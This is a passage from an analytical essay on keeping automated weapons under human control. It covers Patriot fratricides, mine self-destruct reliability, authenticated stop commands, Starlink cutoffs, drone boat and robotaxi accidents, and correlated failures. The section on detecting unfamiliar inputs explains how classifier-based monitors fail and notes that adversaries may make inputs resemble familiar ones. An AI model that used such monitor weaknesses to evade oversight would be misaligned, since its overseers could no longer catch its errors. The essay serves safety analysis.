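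The Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real. The American investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

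### The Patriot and the American F/A-18

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. According to the official investigation, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Their agreement made all three groups more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

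Scharre gives a different account, based partly on correspondence with an Army researcher. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their Patriots in standby to prevent automatic launches. A battery then picked up a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, either not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It fired at once, and the missile may have hit the F/A-18 by chance.

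According to the official summary, people decided to fire, but in Scharre's account the operator did not intend the change to "ready" as an order to launch. The official summary is stronger evidence for the exchange between the batteries and the command centre, but it does not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol guessed that two similar radars tracking the same object could have created a false target. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but it does not give details either.

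It is also unclear how long the crews had to decide. The Washington Post report gives only the interval of seconds between the two batteries' detections. On the official account, the second battery's report may have removed the last reason to hesitate. That report would have been valuable if the batteries had been likely to make different mistakes. Two independent observers who each err once in 100 cases err together once in 10,000, but if they use the same type of radar and software and both err for the same reason, the figure could stay close to one in 100.

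The causes went back well before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports on a study of the shootings for the Army. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but operator training did not cover this. The system had become more automatic over 25 years, while crews still trained with routine drills and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry, which Hawley quotes, considered Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

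A person can reject a machine's warning when they have another reason to doubt it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Patriot crews had less reason to doubt their warnings, because a single missile aimed at a battery near the front was plausible.

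### Faster defence and supervision of modes

The same war provides the best argument for automatic defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The missiles killed no coalition troops. A rule that made crews wait until they were certain might have prevented both shootings, but it could have let a missile through to a crowded base.

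That argument justifies speed against ballistic missiles more than it justifies the way crews used Patriot in 2003. The Defense Science Board says that the largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, but that coalition aircraft in Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. Batteries may observe friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate is serious. If there were two million observations, two shootings would be an error rate of one in a million, but the two shootings were among the 11 engagements by American Patriots. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army (2004) said it had added satellite radios that gave battalions a better picture of the airspace.

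Crews can supervise a system without slowing it down if they decide when it is in automatic mode and leave the individual shots to it. The ICRC makes a similar distinction between intervening in a specific function and intervening in general goals. Suppose a friendly aircraft passes a battery every two minutes, or 720 times a day. If the battery stays in automatic mode all day, all 720 aircraft depend on the computer's classification. Only two or three depend on it if the crew switch to automatic for five minutes when another sensor reports a missile launch.

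Authorising automatic fire before an attack arrives gives people a decision they have time to make. A commander who receives two minutes' warning can check whether friendly aircraft are nearby, warn them and authorise automatic fire, even though nobody could judge each incoming missile. The close-in gun can work the same way, which is a much better use of a person than asking them to veto a two-second burst.

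Supervising modes still requires the ICRC's three conditions, and the loss of the F/A-18 shows how it can fail. If Scharre's account is correct, the Army had put its Patriots in standby so that people would control when they could fire, but the operator did not realise what leaving standby would do. The screen should therefore show which mode the next command will activate and whether the system will then fire by itself. Designers could also make automatic mode expire after a few minutes unless the crew renew it, so that forgetting it does not leave every passing aircraft at risk. On a ship under a long attack, renewal would need to be quick, because a gun that returned to manual approval at the wrong moment could leave the crew undefended.

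## Disablement by timer, battery or remote command

When an automatic mode expires unless the crew renew it, a weapon loses its ability to attack if they don't renew it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 set rules with a similar effect for sea mines and torpedoes. It bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also bans anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing.

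The rule on drifting mines works like a lost-link response with a threshold of one hour. In a current of one metre a second, a mine can drift 3.6 km in that time. Anchored mines are allowed no such delay once they break loose, but their designers can meet the rule without a timer. While the mine is moored, the pull of its cable holds a switch closed in the firing circuit. If the cable snaps, a spring opens the switch, but if rust has jammed the spring, the mine stays live as it drifts away.

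*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern mines that sense a passing ship. The study concludes that the treaty has still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### Why a dying battery is more dependable than a charge

Self-destruction needs several parts to work one after another. A timer has to run out, a circuit deliver a pulse of energy, and a detonator set off the main charge. If each step works 98% of the time and the steps fail independently, the mechanism destroys the munition only 94% of the time.

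Self-neutralisation leaves the explosive in place but breaks the firing chain, for example by opening a switch or moving the detonator out of line. This is safer for anyone nearby because nothing explodes, but a part still has to move at the right time, perhaps after weeks in mud.

A mine with an electronic fuze self-deactivates when its battery runs down, because it needs current both to sense a target and to fire its detonator. No part has to switch on or move, and the battery drains even if other parts have failed. A self-destructing mine stays live if its clock breaks, whereas a cracked battery usually makes a self-deactivating mine harmless too early. The dangerous fault is a battery that lasts too long, which could happen if the mine draws less current than its designers expected.

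Self-deactivation can't disable a mine that fires mechanically when somebody steps on it. It also gives no visible sign, so people clearing a minefield have to treat every mine as live. When a mine self-destructs, the explosion at least shows that it is gone.

### The standard in Amended Protocol II

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains the main treaty standard for these mechanisms. It came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 106 parties.

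Suppose an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines from aircraft. The protocol allows at most 10% of them, or 1,000, to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and at most one in 1,000 of the original mines, or ten, may still function after 120 days. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may therefore fail in only 1% of them.

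A better self-destruct mechanism lets the army meet the standard with a less reliable backup. If only 5% of the mines fail to self-destruct, for example, the backup can fail in 2% of those mines.

The 1% applies to mines that already have a fault, and these may not behave like the rest. For example, a fault might stop the clock and also reduce the current the mine draws, so that the battery outlasts the 120 days. Engineers who measured battery life only in mines without faults would miss this.

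The standard also allows 1,000 live mines to remain for up to three months. It counts only mines that have armed and measures only whether they still function as mines, so a lot of explosive can stay on the ground. An anti-handling device, which sets off a mine when someone tries to move it, could also remain dangerous if it had its own battery. The protocol therefore bans anti-handling devices that can keep working after a self-deactivating mine has deactivated.

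For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-personnel mines do not need them if they are inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor. Here the protocol restricts the mine's environment instead of the mine itself. Before leaving, the soldiers must either clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for it.

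### The M85 in Lebanon

Percentages in a treaty are useful only if tests can predict what happens in war. The Israeli M85, a bomblet weighing about 300 grams, is a rare case in which researchers could compare test results with results in war. An artillery shell releases 49 of these bomblets over a target. King, Dullum and Østern studied their reliability in *M85* (2007) for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines. States were then negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, and some wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms.

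The M85 submunition is designed to explode on impact. In case the impact fuze fails, it also lights a slow-burning delay as it arms in the air, which should set it off 15 seconds later, usually five to seven seconds after it lands. Most sources claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
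| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

King and colleagues worked out the Lebanese rates by counting shell parts and searching the ground for duds. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. At Bafliyah, including three such shells would have doubled the rate to 25%. But clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, so the dud rates at these sites may be higher than average. King and colleagues do not present 10% as the average for the whole war.

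Norwegian People's Aid also opposed the exemption, but neither its views nor the choice of sites can reconcile the results with the claimed 1% failure rate. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of 19 or more duds among 196 would be less than one in a trillion.

The Norwegian trial involved thousands of bomblets but hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism, because the bomblets fell on hard gravel and nearly all exploded on impact. The mechanism had to act in only 35 cases and worked in 26 of them (74%). Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

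The backup fuze can help only to a limited extent because both fuzes use the same detonator and neither works unless the bomblet finishes arming. As the bomblets leave the spinning shell, one can lever against the next and crimp the slot in which its arming slide moves, which disables both fuzes. Other bomblets lose the ribbon that helps them arm, which also disables both.

About half of the Lebanese duds had armed fully, which would be about 5% of the bomblets at the three sites. That is hard to explain if the two fuzes fail independently. A backup fuze that works 74% of the time would leave 5% unexploded only if about 20% had failed on impact, compared with less than 0.4% in Norway. King and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for such duds, a faulty explosive component such as the detonator.

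A larger propellant charge can also raise the failure rate, because it makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. The Norwegian failure rate rose to 1.47% at the largest charge tested, and Israel has guns that can use a larger charge than that. Rough handling and age can also damage bomblets, and the burning delay is particularly sensitive to age. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, so soft ground cannot explain much of the result there. The M85 would probably have done worse on mud or snow.

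The M85 has no battery that would eventually run down and disable it. In April 2007, almost eight months after the war, a woman in the village of Aynata disturbed a buried M85 while gardening, and it killed her.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* rejects claims that bomblets can have a failure rate as low as 1% in combat. It adds that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon in 2006.

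### American mines in the Gulf War

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gator mines dropped from aircraft. They set the timers to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to a later Army manual, such mines start to destroy themselves after 80% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after three hours and 12 minutes. Each mine also tests its circuits as it arms, and destroys itself at once if it finds a fault.

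*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined how reliably US mines had disabled themselves. The Department of Defense claimed that 99.99% of the mines self-destruct and that the batteries of more than 99.999% die within 120 days. At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

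The Department of Defense objected that the contractor's data were unreliable. The contractor had reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432 of them. GAO could not resolve this serious discrepancy. But excluding all mines of that type still leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as the claimed rate implies. The department offered no count of its own, and its manager for mines had visited the clearance work and reported that the records were thorough.

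The Pentagon's claim was supported by much better test results than the claim for the M85. Over 14 years, testers set out almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground, and none remained live afterwards. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, they would have expected six or seven to remain live.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of failure. In tests of the Gator, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. A mine that never arms may never start its countdown, so testers need not count it as a self-destruct failure, but it still leaves explosive on the ground. At those rates, the war would have left at least 3,500 unarmed Gators. The Pentagon's figure and the contractor's count could therefore both be roughly right.

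According to the Army's own manual, 2% to 5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which would be about 2,400 to 5,900 of those used in the war. A 5% failure rate is 500 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, but half the rate Amended Protocol II allows in the first 30 days.

Terrain and weather add to the failures. Mines can come to rest on their edges, break apart on concrete or disappear under blowing sand. But some test conditions are harsher than the battlefield. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) notes that one batch of rockets had a 23% dud rate after testers cooled it to −25°F (−32°C), and that the Army had not retested those rockets at temperatures like those in the Gulf.

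Mines that fail to arm can still be dangerous. In one test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. Members of the clearance team also described what they thought were Gator mines exploding more than a year after the war. There was no apparent trigger, and they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, those mines were still dangerous after their batteries had died.

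A timer also protects friendly troops only if they know about it. Aircraft flew more than 35 Gator missions that were not reported or recorded, according to an Army report cited by GAO, and American units later found themselves driving through the minefields. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official quoted by Human Rights Watch, said many officers had told him they would never use scattered mines in their own area of operations. As a precaution, disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, about one and a half times the longest timer setting.

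### Timers and batteries on weapons that move

A loitering munition can use the same mechanisms, and its flight time is also limited. If the timer on the hypothetical munition fails, the munition still comes down when its flight battery runs out, whereas a mine with a failed timer can stay armed for months.

The munition's fuze may stay live after the motor stops, particularly if the fuze has its own battery. Designers can instead store the firing energy in a capacitor and connect a resistor that drains it. If the stored energy halves every minute once the supply stops, less than a thousandth is left after ten minutes. Like a dying battery, this method works without anything having to switch on. A broken resistor would stop the drain, so a careful designer would fit two.

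Battery exhaustion does not reliably disable a weapon that can recharge. A ground robot that returns to a charger, or a sea drone with solar panels, may never run out of power permanently. Draining an ordinary rechargeable battery would not count as self-deactivation under Amended Protocol II, because the exhaustion is reversible. Designers could add a small battery to power the fuze that only a person can replace.

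Soldiers also know less about where a mobile weapon will end up. An army that scatters mines can record the area and the self-destruct time, as the protocol requires. The invented munition can come down anywhere in its 100 square kilometres, or outside that area if its navigation fails. If 100 such munitions find no target and 10% fail to self-destruct, people may have to search the whole area for ten live warheads.

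The figures for the M85 and the Gator measure how often a mechanism gets rid of a munition left on the ground, not how often it would stop a working weapon that is still selecting targets. Its success at stopping such a weapon would depend on whether the fault that makes the weapon dangerous also affects the mechanism, as a timer fault would if one timer controlled both the search and the self-destruction. The mechanism would be much more likely to work if it had its own clock, power supply and detonator.

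Engineers should also test the backup alone. The testers in the Norwegian trial would have learned far more about the M85's self-destruct mechanism if they had disabled the impact fuze. To show with 95% confidence that a mechanism fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 attempts without a failure. For the invented munition, they would have to prevent the normal end of the mission 300 times and check that the backup worked each time.

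### The link, the key and the authority

A timer runs for its set time regardless of new events. If a ceasefire begins 20 minutes into the munition's search, somebody has to send a command to disable it before the timer expires. This requires a working link, a key that proves the command is genuine, and a person with the authority to send it.

In a common form of authentication, the control station uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the command and sends the code with it. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and obeys only if the codes match. If the code is 64 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching. An enemy could still record a genuine command and replay it later, so each command also needs a serial number, and the weapon rejects any command whose number it has already accepted.

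Stealing the key is a much more realistic way to forge a command. If 40 munitions share a key, an enemy who recovers one dud and extracts the key could disable the other 39. Giving each munition its own key limits the loss to that munition. Alternatively, designers can use digital signatures. Each munition then stores a key that can check commands but not create them, so capturing one doesn't help the enemy forge a command.

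A stop command could also fail if the only unit near the munition did not have the munition's key. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado similarly lacked the codes for one identification mode.

Who may send a command should depend on how much harm a mistaken or forged one would do. An order to hold fire for five minutes would do little harm, so a force could let any operator send it to all 40 munitions at once. A self-destruct order would destroy the weapons and drop debris on anyone below, so it would be sensible to require a separate key for each munition and a second person's consent.

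If the munition may attack only under an authorisation that expires, the operator can also disable it by not renewing the authorisation. Like letting the battery run out, this method does not require anything to work at the last moment, but it lets an enemy disable the munition by jamming the renewal signal.

### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

A forged command is a far more serious risk for a nuclear missile. American warheads have permissive action links, which War on the Rocks describes as codes that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. These links are a safeguard before launch and cannot call back a missile already in flight.

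In *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed giving countries a way to destroy their own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. He argued that designers could prevent another country from using the system to destroy missiles whose launch was authorised. He also cited a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that requires each country to try to render harmless or destroy its own nuclear weapon after an accident.

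Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the author Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Air Force test missiles usually carried explosives on the airframe that people on the ground could set off by radio if a missile flew off course. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight. General Power, its commander, thought that the mere existence of such a mechanism would let informed agents turn the weapon into a dud.

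Frankel's claim and Power's objection can both be partly right. Good authentication makes it practically impossible to guess the command, but it doesn't stop an insider from stealing the key. If each missile had its own key, a thief with one key could destroy only one missile, but the full list of keys would need protection as strict as that for the launch codes. Even if nobody stole a key, the system could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends partly on what the enemy believes. A government that wrongly thought it had the keys might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

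Officers would also have only minutes to confirm that nobody had authorised the launch and send the command. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but its warheads separate from the rocket within minutes, and explosives on the airframe would be useless after that. A receiver in each warhead would give officers more time but would require altering the warheads.

The Strategic Air Command's objection is much weaker for the invented munition. If an enemy steals the stop command, the force loses a mission and perhaps 40 munitions, not its protection against nuclear attack. Without a stop command, the force may be unable to protect people in the square when conditions change. The test missiles are a closer comparison, because the Air Force accepted the same risk with them so that it could stop a missile that strayed.

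### Switches that suppliers hold

A company that supplies the communications link for a force's weapons may also be able to disable them by cutting it off. In early 2026, SpaceX cut off Russian forces in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Russian units had been using contraband Starlink terminals and had mounted some on strike drones.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request. DroneXL (2026) reported that terminals exceeding the limit lost their connection and displayed the message "Movement speed is too high". Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) gives the limit as 90 km an hour, citing Elon Musk and Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, while Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* and Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* give 75 km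 an hour, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry's news site.

Speed is easy to measure but does not show who owns a drone. A 75 km/h limit would disconnect the invented munition, which flies at 108 km/h, along with any Ukrainian drone flying that fast. A Russian drone flying at 70 km/h would stay connected. An adviser to Ukraine's Defense Ministry described the limit as a temporary emergency measure, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*.

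SpaceX then began to check registration instead. Kolomychenko (2026) reports that the company started deactivating terminals in Ukraine that were not in either of two Ukrainian databases. On 4 February, Russian military bloggers reported that front-line troops had lost access, according to Meduza. A Moscow politician quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* called the result "a hellish mess".

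The register distinguishes users much better than a speed limit does, but it gave Russia a reason to target people who could register terminals. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that Russia pays people in Ukraine to register terminals and blackmails the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war into doing so. When Ukraine exposes a paid agent, it blocks every terminal that person has registered.

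Cutting off a terminal disables the link but not necessarily the weapon. If the drone is preset to continue to its target when it loses the link, a supplier that cuts the link to prevent an attack could remove the last chance to abort it.

The supplier also decides when to use the switch. Meduza notes that SpaceX had previously seemed willing to overlook Russia's use of Starlink, so Ukraine depended on a private company to act. A force that buys its link from such a company runs the opposite risk, that the company could cut the link because of a legal dispute, political pressure or a mistake. The company has a means to intervene, which is one of the ICRC's three conditions for supervision, but its staff probably do not know what a particular drone is about to hit. The force can protect itself by adding a second link from another supplier, but the first company could then not stop the weapons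 even when it had good reason to.

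## Unforeseen and fast-changing conditions

Preset controls can fail even when nothing malfunctions, because people chose them for conditions that have since changed or that were simpler than the real ones. For example, SpaceX's speed limit on Starlink terminals could work as intended and still disconnect a Ukrainian drone that flew too fast. Civilians may arrive after the last check, or the weapon may meet a situation that none of its rules covers. The fallback action may itself hurt someone. Reactions that are harmless in one weapon can become dangerous when many weapons react together, or when two sides' weapons react to each other.

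### Facts that go out of date

Suppose scouts confirm that there are no civilians in the invented munition's search area, and that civilians then enter it at an average rate of 0.1 arrivals an hour, or one every ten hours. Call the rate λ and the time since the check T. To find the chance that somebody has arrived, divide T into n short intervals, each with a chance of about λT/n of an arrival. The chance that nobody arrives in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one arrival is therefore:

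> P = 1 − e^(−λT)

This comes to about 5% after half an hour and 18% after two hours.

Instead of shortening the search, people could write a finer abort rule. If the rule catches three in four arrivals, the rate of missed arrivals falls to 0.025 an hour, and the chance of missing one during a two-hour search falls to 5%. But the munition then has to recognise most of the people who arrive, including those under trees or indoors. A half-hour search gives the same 5% without requiring the munition to recognise anyone, and it leaves less time for unforeseen changes.

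A shorter search is less likely to find a radar, but the force can still search for two hours in total by flying four half-hour missions and checking the area before each one. If the munition strikes at a random moment in a single two-hour search, the chance that somebody has arrived since the last check averages 9.4%. With a check every half hour, it averages 2.5%. The force has to make three more checks, though, and each may mean sending a scout or a surveillance drone into enemy territory.

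The formula assumes that people arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is often untrue in war. If fighting in the next valley raises the rate to two arrivals an hour, the chance of an arrival within half an hour increases to 63%. A force is also more likely to launch the munition once fighting has started, so a rate measured during a quiet week could be badly wrong. The ICRC expects users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, which would surely include refugees leaving a known battle.

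Stored information can be out of date before a mission begins. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had chosen the target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that analysts had used a flawed method to locate the agency, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's new address. China has never accepted that the strike was an accident. If the American account is correct, a device like Arkin's governor that relied on the same databases would have allowed the attack.

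### Situations that no rule covers

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by FAS, an American research group, listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as one cause of unintended attacks. Designers can't write a preset response specifically for a situation they haven't anticipated, because they have to define the condition that triggers it. In such a situation the weapon still follows rules written for other situations, sometimes with bad results.

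An accident in June 2025 appears to be an example. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). A support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of a harbour in California, and the drone's autonomous mode was supposed to stay off until it was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked the mode. The software required the drone to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but the drone was still tied to the towboat. It sped away, swung from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another towboat crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured.

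Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible rule at sea, but a drone on a shorter tow rope can never satisfy it, and each attempt drags the towboat along. Manson's account is the only evidence that the rule contributed to the accident. The Navy command's statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* mentions only an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. Manson also writes that nobody has explained why the drone then turned back towards the capsized boat.

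According to Manson, the drone boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode. These changes make the same accident less likely, but they don't give the software a set response for when the boat is being towed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can also add a monitor that detects sensor readings unlike those in the software's training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. The weapon can then take the same fallback action whenever readings are unfamiliar, so designers don't have to predict which unfamiliar conditions it will meet.

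The obvious method, using the classifier's own confidence, can fail because a classifier can be confident and wrong. Suppose the invented munition's camera software sorts images into two classes, radar vehicles and lorries. It scores each image for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In the usual conversion, scores of 6 and 1 give e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3% confidence that the image shows a radar vehicle. Scores of −10 and −15 give the same percentage, because only the difference between the scores matters. The 99.3% therefore means that the image fits one class much better than the other, even if it fits neither well. An ambulance with a satellite dish on its roof could easily get such a result.

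Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported in 2017 that a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. They still found confidence useful as a basic detector of unfamiliar images, which tend to get lower values than familiar ones. In a 2018 comparison by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, a detector of this kind set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. Their own method, ODIN, reduced the second figure to 4.3% by rescaling the scores and slightly altering each image before measuring confidence.

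Detectors of unfamiliar images do much worse when those images resemble familiar ones. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, tests similar and very different images separately. One of the stronger methods ranked a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one about 96% of the time when the two kinds differed greatly, but only about 78% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 50%. These tests used everyday photographs, so the numbers do not carry over to a weapon's sensors, but the gap between easy and hard cases probably does. An enemy would also try to make every unfamiliar input resemble a familiar one.

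In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that better scoring cannot fully solve this. A classifier is trained only to separate its classes, so it may not learn other features. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A separate model trained to represent all familiar images might do better, but it can still compare only what its sensors record.

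This restriction matters a great deal for a munition that homes in on radar signals. A detector of this kind could flag an unfamiliar signal, but it would miss a change in the surroundings that leaves the signal the same, such as a bus parking beside the radar.

### Fallback actions that do harm

Even when a monitor correctly reports a problem, the weapon still needs a safe response, and stopping may not be one, even for a boat. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, boats rejected their inputs and "automatically idled". The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

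The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, says more than a dozen boats idled. Neither account makes clear whether designers had chosen idling as a safety response, but the effect was the same. More than a dozen boats idling in the middle of an exercise can obstruct everyone else, whereas one idling on an empty sea would be a nuisance.

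Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that large exercises are the right place to find such faults and that engineers fixed this one before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Both the warning and the reply are reasonable, since it is better to find the fault in an exercise, but drifting boats are still dangerous there.

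Two months later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side and flew over its deck. Reuters attributes the stall to a glitch and does not describe it as a safety response, but a boat that stops deliberately obstructs other boats just as much.

A civilian case shows that moving can be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after impact. Its software then started pulling the car over to get it out of traffic.

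The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was badly injured but survived.

The software had classified the accident as a side impact, after which pulling over might have been sensible. Exponent, the engineering consultancy behind one of the two reports, found that the car had misjudged the woman's location, its own location and which part of it had hit her (Carrier Management, 2024). The system was not good enough for the situation, even though Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman.

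The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Military designers should also be careful about calling a fallback action "safe", because people may then be less likely to ask whom it could hurt.

A much cruder monitor cut the dragging short. The woman's body obstructed the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected that the car was not moving properly and stopped it, still without detecting that anyone was underneath. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A similar check could help the invented munition. If it pulled out whenever its movement stopped matching the autopilot's commands, it could respond to ice, a damaged wing or a fault nobody had listed.

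Cruise's remote staff might have prevented the dragging, but when they connected, within five seconds of the impact, the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before moving again. Waiting would have briefly blocked a lane, a minor problem compared with the risk of moving. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. According to Krisher (2023), the update keeps them stationary in similar cases.

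That is a better response to this kind of accident, but staying still can also cause harm. Koopman notes that Cruise had already come into conflict with the city because its cars got in the way of emergency crews. A fallback action therefore needs its own check of the surroundings and, ideally, an alternative.

The hypothetical munition's fallback might be to ditch in a lake that had no one on it when planners chose it. By the time the munition arrives, villagers fleeing the fighting might be crossing the lake in boats. The munition could use a camera to detect them and divert to a second site. Unlike a taxi, it cannot stop and wait for a person to look at the images, and can only circle until its battery runs low.

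### Shared failures

Suppose each of 40 munitions has a 1% chance of malfunctioning on a mission. If the faults are independent, all 40 will practically never malfunction together. If the malfunctions come from a single fault in shared software, there is a 1% chance that all 40 will malfunction together. Both cases average 0.4 malfunctions per mission, so a reliability figure based on averages would not show the difference. That difference would matter greatly to a commander who relied on the other 39 munitions if one failed.

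A preset response that works for one weapon can cause trouble when every weapon carries it out at once. One munition that loses its link can fly to the lake and ditch. If jamming cuts off all 40, they may converge on the lake within minutes and collide above people. Planners can reduce this risk by assigning the munitions different ditching sites and flight altitudes. They could also use software from different suppliers, but that would cost more and make the group harder to test.

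Weapons that coordinate with each other are harder still to predict. The ICRC warns that the behavior of complex swarms may be predictable only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm if it relied on machine learning, and concludes that the weapon would probably be unlawful by nature. Probability alone seems a weak reason for that conclusion, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. But gunners have measured how shells scatter under many conditions, and one shell's error does not change where the next one goes, whereas one drone's mistake may alter what all the others in a swarm do.

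### Opposing systems and the flash crash

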